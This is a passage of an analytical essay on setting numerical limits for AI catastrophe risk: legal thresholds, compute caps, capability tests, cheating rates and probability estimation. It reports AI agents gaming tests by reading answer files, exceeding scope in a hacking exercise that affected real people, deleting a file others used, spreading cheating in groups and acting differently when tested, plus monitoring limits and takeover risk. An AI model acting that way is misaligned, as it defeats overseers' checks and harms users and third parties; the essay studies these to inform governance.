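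Another trade-off is between reducing the risk and the sacrifices this requires. Russell's figure leaves those sacrifices out, while the AI Futures Project's depends heavily on them, because the group asks how far the United States can slow down without losing its lead over China. A state could set a fixed upper limit without considering the sacrifices, and consider them only below that limit, under the British ALARP duty. It would then have to decide what to do if no developer could get below the limit. A regulator can order a nuclear plant to shut down, but a state that stops its own AI developers doesn't stop those abroad.

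The third trade-off arises because risk estimates are uncertain. A regulator can wrongly stop a safe model or wrongly allow a dangerous one, and making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. If estimates may be ten times too low, a regulator who wants the true risk below 1 in 5,000 has to require an estimate below 1 in 50,000, and will reject some models that were safe enough. A wide margin is easy to defend when the harm is as irreversible as extinction. People who expect great benefits from AI will want a narrower one, because delaying those benefits also harms people.

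These disagreements matter less if the risk is as high as some forecasters believe. Noetel cites forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. If every such catastrophe meant extinction, the lowest estimate would be about 1 in 3,700 a year, which exceeds even the limit of 1 in 10,000. Most of the catastrophes they have in mind would presumably kill fewer people, so the comparison is rough, and it depends on estimates that nobody can check well. But anyone who trusts those estimates and accepts any of the yearly limits in the table would have to conclude that AI is too dangerous now.

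### What laws and companies say so far

Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" have duties under the European Union's AI Act, and they can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signatories must define acceptance criteria for each such risk, including the use of AI to make biological weapons and the loss of human control. The criteria are usually measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which must be beyond what the model can already do. Companies may add estimates of risk. They must also include a safety margin, justify their criteria, and hold back a model if the risk is not acceptable. The Code resembles the procedural reading of the Swiss climate judgment in that it sets no maximum probability and lets each company choose its own criteria.

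California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a severity threshold for catastrophic risk but gives no probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only listed kinds of incident, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. New York's legislature originally passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought the wording close to California's.

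The definition uses the words "foreseeable and material" where a nuclear rule would use a probability, and it is unclear how likely an event must be to qualify. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 60 deaths might be immaterial, but the same chance of 60 million deaths surely isn't, and the definition covers both without distinguishing them. It also excludes damage that builds up over many small incidents, because the harm must come from a single incident.

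Companies therefore make much of this choice themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

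Caution about numbers can't fully explain why companies lack definite risk tolerances, because a company could have described in words the harm it won't risk and the evidence that would make it stop. The scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do, and they depend more on whether a commitment exists than on its quality. Some of the same researchers had written the scoring criteria and had suggested, as an example of a tolerance a company could state today, a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit is not strict, but the companies still had nothing as definite.

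A company can also easily relax a risk tolerance it has not stated. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. Some companies measure their risk against competitors' models, so if one lowers its standards, others may follow. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a breach, and the fine does little to constrain a company whose framework contains few commitments.

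### Who may choose the number

Companies now decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, mostly without saying so. They have the best information, but they also have a direct interest in the answer. Fortune (2026) reported that Russell thinks the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, even a company whose managers would prefer a strict limit will settle for whatever limit its rivals will accept. Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

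Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds, because the danger falls mainly on people outside the AI companies and regulators have better incentives to protect them. Russell likewise told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which would mean separate figures for, say, 1,000 deaths and for extinction.

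Specialists are less willing to leave the setting of thresholds to governments alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts from academia, government, business and civil society in late 2024. The experts generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than companies or governments acting alone. They saw conflicts of interest as a major problem. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, and cared least about whether a threshold was quantitative. As a basis for a risk threshold, cost-benefit analysis had more support than the public's preferences, though the experts reached no consensus.

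That last result is a problem for anyone who wants the risk limit to have democratic authority. Experts can estimate how likely an attack is, but they have no special standing to decide how many lives a medical breakthrough is worth. Regulators who faced this problem in other fields usually combined expert analysis with public or political judgment. American nuclear officials consulted the public on their safety goals, and Dutch analysts calculated what different flood standards would cost before parliament put one into law. A state could do the same for AI by having specialists publish several possible limits, with the expected deaths and delays under each, and letting elected politicians choose.

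The people who choose the acceptable probability will be only some of the people who bear the risk. People who live behind Dutch dikes can vote for the parliament that decides how strong the dikes must be. An AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere, but only a few countries have companies that train the most capable models. If the United States accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe, Switzerland would face roughly the same chance without any say. Switzerland could restrict the models that companies sell there, but that would do little to protect it from an engineered pandemic that began elsewhere.

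## Limits on computing power, capabilities and measured behaviour

A government can choose an acceptable probability of AI catastrophe, but inspectors can't measure the actual probability. They can measure how much computing power a developer used, what its model can do in tests, and how often the model misbehaves in them. Lawmakers and companies already set numerical thresholds for these quantities, though some of the quantities track the danger more closely than others.

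### What a training operation count is

Each FLOP in a compute threshold is one addition or multiplication. Engineers can estimate the total from the model's design, because training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For a model that uses a trillion parameters on each of 20 trillion tokens, the sum is:

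6 × 10¹² parameters × 2 × 10¹³ tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

They can also estimate it from the hardware. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need at least two weeks for this run. An auditor can check one estimate against the other. The developer also knows the approximate total before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

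### Lines that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original training run. From 2027, a California state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year.

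None of these laws bans a model for exceeding the compute threshold, but they require its developer to do things such as assess risks, publish documents and report incidents. Including a harmless model therefore does little harm, whereas a dangerous model below the threshold goes unexamined. Koessler and colleagues recommended using compute to identify models that need closer examination.

A cap forbids training runs above a certain size, so setting it at the wrong level does much more harm. A cap that is too low deprives people of useful models, and one that is too high allows the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

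### Proposals for a cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, has drafted a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous AI research. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires monitoring above 10²², and forbids post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³. It covers computer clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100 chips.

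Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week to reach the monitoring line and about two years to reach the cap, so someone with fewer chips could hardly break the ban in secret. The cap is very strict, since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times the limit.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had earlier proposed a treaty whose main provision was a ban above a compute threshold. The difficulty for any such treaty is where to set the threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts from fundamental uncertainty about how much compute dangerous AI would need. A commenter on MIRI's post thought that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, and argued that governments should not adopt a plan that depends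 on enforcing a limit that low, because they could not enforce it. MIRI's threshold is therefore a cautious guess that also has to be enforceable, and is not derived from a tolerable probability of extinction.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is close to a threefold fall each year. If it continues, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP permits after one year what 3 × 10²⁶ permitted at first, and after two years what 9 × 10²⁶ permitted. In words:

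what a cap permits later, in today's compute = cap × (yearly fall)^years

The estimate of the halving time is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14 months, and progress may have sped up since. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, studied one developer from the inside for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research on AI.

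That figure covers every source of progress, including bigger training runs, so it doesn't directly measure the fall in compute needed for a given ability. If that fall has also doubled in speed, it is now about ninefold a year. The table shows how each rate would affect a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the cap permits after two years | Cap needed by then to stay as strict |
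|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold (about every 8 months) | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5.3-fold (every 5 months) | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 9-fold (if progress has doubled in speed) | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

A tonne of CO2 released in 2028 will cause about as much warming as one released in 2026, so a carbon budget needs no correction of this kind. A legislature could write a falling cap into law, but it would need to know how fast to lower it, and AI companies hold the best evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors.

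MIRI's proposed treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Without that restriction, if efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a training run at the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations would after about two years be equivalent to one of 10²⁵ today. A ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on huge training runs, because a new idea can fit in a few pages.

### Post-training and inference

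An operation count is also incomplete if it stops at the original training run. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of its earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training compute. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, and that a version with the additional training, on the same base model, solved 90.5%. California's count would include the extra training, and MIRI gives post-training a stricter cap than training from scratch.

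Counts of training computation exclude inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it. Developers can get better results from the same model by running it for longer on a problem or by running many copies at once. They can also use it to do the research that produces the next model.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project propose limiting capabilities research directly, by capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Each company would log every job with its chip-hours, convert different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It might publish the split every two weeks for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, an unrestricted company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work and 19% to serve customers, while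 a restricted one uses 20% and 51%.

In the version on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to spend the year on stronger rules. They admit that "capabilities work" is hard to define, and that a company under pressure could misclassify jobs or buy compute elsewhere. They think extra auditing could keep the error at around 6%.

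A cap on the share of compute used for research also differs from a carbon budget because the absolute amount of research can keep growing. If a company's total compute doubles, 15% of it is as much as 30% was before. The cap still makes the company slower than it could have been without it.

Auditing compute may be useful whatever limit a government chooses. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all restrictions on the inputs to AI research depend on such audits, even a rule that delays a company's use of its own new models. Without audits, a company could break that rule using unmonitored chips.

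### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is more directly related to the danger than an operation count, because it concerns what a model can do. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help people with only basic training to create a known biological or chemical threat. A "High" model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the higher "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI uses test results and expert judgement to decide which level a model has reached. The framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it doesn't give a probability that a "High" model will cause it.

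When a model crosses a threshold, its developer usually adds protections rather than stopping. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. It added filters against dangerous requests, strengthened its security against theft of the weights, and released the model.

Tests can miss a model's abilities if the tester gives it poor tools or too little time, or if people later find better ways to use it. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which would make risk estimates based on testing less reliable.

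Cheating can also raise scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 frontier models on a set of hacking tasks and found that they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from files in the testing system. If a rule required stronger security at a certain score, cheating could trigger it too early. That is safer than triggering it too late, and a model that breaks into the testing system has shown some hacking ability anyway.

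### Time horizons as a scale

A state that wanted a single measure of AI capability could use METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR hires skilled people to attempt the tasks, runs each agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human completion time. A ten-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can manage, and the agent may finish in much less than ten hours.

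*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a limit of 40 hours, a working week, in about two months.

An alert value like the one for Dutch dikes, set at half the permitted time horizon, would give an AI developer 3.6 months to prepare. METR needs at least one to two weeks of that for an evaluation, and the developer would have to build and test new safeguards in the remaining time.

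The horizon could also determine when a company must stop using its own models for research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a "freeze", under which a company may not use any model above a chosen level to do AI research. elifland and romeo think caps on research compute are about as good as a freeze or slightly better, since caps slow progress immediately, and would ideally use both.

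Measurements of the most capable models are imprecise. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, time horizons take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. Part of the problem was that the best models could complete nearly all of METR's older tasks, and its harder tasks address this.

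The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's figures are therefore good evidence of how fast AI is improving, but weaker evidence of whether a particular model's horizon is above or below 40 hours, which a legal limit depends on.

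Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also do not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature.

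This is a serious problem for adding up abilities. It matters less for a ceiling, which only requires knowing whether a model is above or below it. But the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a ceiling on time horizons would do little to address the risk of biological weapons. A state would need a separate scale for each kind of harm.

### A deliberate reduction

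Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to make the model worse at hacking. It did not want the release to extend what freely available models could do. Constantin reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test, compared with 90.5% for the version trained on all the data. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%.

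The case shows that a developer can deliberately lower one dangerous ability while keeping most of the others. K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the reduction frank and unusual for a model launch.

However, the cuts reversed less than 10 of the 57 percentage points that K3.1 Pro had gained over K3. A limit of 50% on this test would have blocked the model with or without the cuts. Moonshot compared its model with the best open models already available, so its standard will loosen whenever a rival publishes a stronger open model. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough chips and skill can train the missing material back in.

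### Limits on misbehaviour

A state could also limit how often an AI agent does something its user or developer forbids. The most commonly measured kind is reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks by cheating instead of doing the work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free some storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

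| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A 5% ceiling would allow the latest models from the two developers with the lowest rates and block the others in the table. Those low rates show that companies can meet the ceiling.

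At least one company has adopted numerical limits on measured behaviour, which most companies have not. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI, which makes Grok, said it would release a system only if it met two limits. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, so a system that lied 49% of the time would still meet the second limit.

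The case for such limits rests on a link between minor cheating and worse conduct. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports this argument, and there is some evidence for it. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study in August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But nobody has shown how much the chance of a catastrophe falls when a cheating rate drops from 8% to 1%.

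The measured cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses an AI monitor to read the records of each run, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of its 475 runs and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6% of its 475, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The difference is six runs, which could easily be chance, yet only GPT-5.5 would meet a 12% limit.

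Small changes in the instructions matter more. Kouremetis found that cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, although four models cheated more. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess as a test of its "ability", and it used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five games. Some of what testers count as cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague request. A company could also meet a limit by writing clearer instructions for the test than its customers write.

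Agents can also cheat more when they work in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did if they saw the cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Tests of single agents therefore provide little evidence of whether a company that runs them in teams is within a limit.

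Better tests can fix some of this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable opportunities to cheat into coding tasks, so that a program can count the cheats without human or AI judges. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But verifying a very low limit takes many runs. To be 95% confident that a rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without an incident.

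Even a perfectly measured rate leaves out how much people use the model and how bad each incident is. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time on a million tasks a day cheats 8,000 times, more than one that cheats 62.8% of the time on 10,000 tasks. A cheating rate is like a car's emissions per kilometre, which must be multiplied by the distance driven to give total emissions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents, rates 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. A limit that counts them all equally would mostly restrict minor incidents.

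### Compared with a tonne of CO2

| | Tonnes of CO2 | Training compute | Tested capability | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people measure it? | Yes, mostly from fuel records | Yes, even before training | Roughly, and worst at the frontier | Yes, but the result depends on the test |
| Does harm rise in proportion? | Nearly, for warming | No, but more compute usually means more ability | No, though it is closest to the danger for the harm tested | Unknown |
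| Is it hard to game? | Fairly | Fairly, if auditors see all the chips | Less so, if companies run their own tests | No, unless outsiders write the tests |
| Does the number keep its meaning? | For centuries | It loosens every year | Yes, but the tests wear out | Only for one model in one setting |

Computing power is the easiest of the AI measures to quantify, and the only one that a state could add up and divide among companies like a carbon budget. It is also the least durable measure. Capability is the closest to what people fear, but a state could only cap it, not budget it, because two models that can each complete ten-hour tasks don't add up to one that can complete twenty-hour tasks. Misbehaviour rates are the easiest to lower without improving how models actually behave.

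The measures have different weaknesses, so a state could use one to compensate for another. Regulators can use a compute threshold to identify which models to examine before training begins. The weakening link between compute and capability matters less if they also test smaller models that perform unexpectedly well. They can then use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a high cheating rate can be a reason to examine a developer more closely when its test scores seem reassuring.

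A regulator who imposed a 10²⁶ cap, a 40-hour ceiling and a 5% limit on cheating would still not know whether together they kept the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 5,000 a year. That requires an estimate of how often models within those limits would lead to mass deaths.

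## How the probability of an AI catastrophe is estimated

Assessors can estimate how often AI would cause mass deaths by counting failures in tests, by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to a harm, or by asking experts what they expect. Tests of frontier AI can't establish probabilities as small as most proposed limits. Published risk models rely heavily on expert judgement, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

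### What a clean test record proves

Suppose each trial of a system has the same chance *p* of failing, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials in a row all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high enough to push that chance below 5%, an unbroken run of successes would be a surprising piece of luck, so a tester who sees one can rule out that *p* with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate that the tester can't rule out is the solution of:

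(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, a tester can say only that the system fails less than once in 100. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one fails.

Aviation's target for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion per flight hour. Showing by testing that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Two papers showed in 1993 that testing therefore can't feasibly confirm that software meets such targets. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates the test times required. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based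 Systems* shows that if all we know about a program is that it has run for *t* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is only about a half.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether backups could help. If separate teams write the same program, the chance that all the versions fail together is tiny only if they fail independently, as with a reactor's backup generators. Confirming that independence would take the same impossible amount of testing. Companies that use one AI model to monitor another have this problem too. If an agent does something dangerous in 1 task in 1,000 and its monitor misses 1 case in 100, dangerous actions go undetected in 1 task in 100,000, provided the monitor is no worse at spotting the agent's actual mistakes than at spotting others. It may be worse if the two models were trained on much the same text, because they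 may share blind spots.

The same rule applies to catastrophes in the real world. From experience alone, it would take 15,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly chance is below 1 in 5,000. Four years without one since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 show only that the yearly chance was below 53%, if it stayed constant. The record is even less informative about extinction, because anyone alive to check it will find that extinction hasn't happened.

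### Why clean AI tests count for less

AI developers can run trials much faster than aircraft makers. A million copies of a model could accumulate 340,000 years of operation in about four months. But the 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials are independent and representative of how people will use the system, and AI tests usually satisfy neither condition.

Copies of a model share the same weights, so they share the same flaws. Running one task 30,000 times mostly shows how the model handles that task, and a flaw that appears only in other situations will not show up. The count of runs also starts again with each new model.

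Testers can't easily make their trials representative either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. But the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. The rate for ordinary customers could be far lower, but it can't be estimated from these runs.

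Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail. If a safeguard fails for 1 request in 10,000, an attacker who tries 10,000 different requests has a 63% chance of getting through.

METR (2026), in its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, warned that models' awareness of being tested may weaken the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If a model misbehaved only when confident that nobody was testing it, a million trials without misbehaviour would provide no evidence about the danger. Training can also produce good test results without good behaviour, and Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks.

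Tests therefore give much better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

### Multiplying the steps to a harm

A risk model is a chain of events from an AI system to a harm, with a probability for each link. It lets assessors estimate the probability of a rare disaster from those of more frequent events, as engineers do for reactors with event trees and fault trees. The table gives a simple risk model of an attack with a biological weapon, using invented figures. The low and high columns show what happens if each best estimate is wrong by a factor of three.

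| Link | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups capable of an attack | 6.7 | 20 | 60 |
| Chance that a group makes an attempt in a year | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Expected successful attacks a year | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The best estimate is 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. The true rate would be about one every 1,350 years if all three inputs were three times too high, and more than one every two years if they were all three times too low. The high figure is 729 times the low one, even though a threefold error is modest for a guess about secretive groups.

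Errors in different links may partly cancel out. If they are independent, and each estimate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of three, the result has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.003 and 0.13. But the errors probably aren't independent, because an assessor who underestimates how much AI helps attackers will probably also underestimate how many groups become capable, how many of them try and how many succeed.

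Because the three figures are multiplied together, a model can add more risk than a test of one skill suggests. If it doubles all three, the expected number of attacks rises eightfold, from 0.02 to 0.16 a year. An experiment that measured only the success rate would show only a doubling.

To compare the result with a limit, an assessor also has to estimate what fraction of successful attacks would be catastrophes. If 1 in 100 killed more than a million people, the best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe would be 1 in 5,000 a year, which equals the example limit in earlier sections. Even if 1 in 100 were exactly right, the low and high cases would be about 1 in 135,000 and 1 in 185.

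A chain also leaves out any path to disaster that nobody thought of. This matters most for loss of control, because assessors have no count of attackers or attempts to start from. Cotra argues that this risk is hard to bound confidently, even for the coming months. AI that improves itself might suddenly become capable of overpowering governments, and nobody knows how likely that is.

### Published risk models

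The most detailed published attempt to put numbers on such chains concerns hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation. For each kind of attack, they estimated the expected damage in dollars a year:

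expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker's chance of success is split into the chances of completing each required step, such as getting into a network and moving from one computer to another.

The researchers estimated each factor for attackers who don't use AI, based on threat reports, past cases and expert review. Data were scarce because attackers publish little and victims often don't disclose attacks. The researchers then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks up to a certain difficulty. They took the tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, so that they could convert a model's test scores into an estimate of damage.

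Nine of the 43 human experts whom the researchers approached gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. A full set required 50 estimates per expert per round, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to cover more scenarios. The model played five different experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the stated ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible totals.

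With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario. For AI that could solve every benchmark task the researchers had chosen, the estimates were much higher and also less certain. Models have improved so much since late 2025 that this second case is probably closer to current AI than the first.

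In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The researchers attribute this partly to the language model's estimate that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the model's ranges for attackers with AI also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those for attackers without it. This cut off the worst outcomes and lowered the average, so part of the apparent reduction comes from the shape of these ranges.

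Human and language-model estimates for the ransomware scenario agreed closely on probabilities, with an average gap of about 6%. On quantities, such as the number of attackers, the language model's figures were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total damage could be more than ten times the language model's. The human experts also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the figure for attackers without AI and gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third as large.

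Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, which a rating of "medium risk" wouldn't allow. This is a good reason to build such models, but splitting a question into links doesn't necessarily make the answer more accurate. Although experts find narrow questions easier, some of the most important effects are interactions between the links. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, and victims who lose enough money improve their defences. A chain of fixed factors leaves out both effects. An expert who estimates the total damage directly can allow for them, but other people then can't see how the expert reached the figure.

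In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues doubt that exact probabilities make sense for unprecedented events. An AI model doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its designers didn't anticipate. In their method, assessors place each likelihood and severity in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude.

The assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm would become possible. They trace the path to that harm, choose bands for the steps, and record their evidence and assumptions. Teams compare their answers and keep the highest reasonable estimate. A workbook then combines the scenarios into a report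 card.

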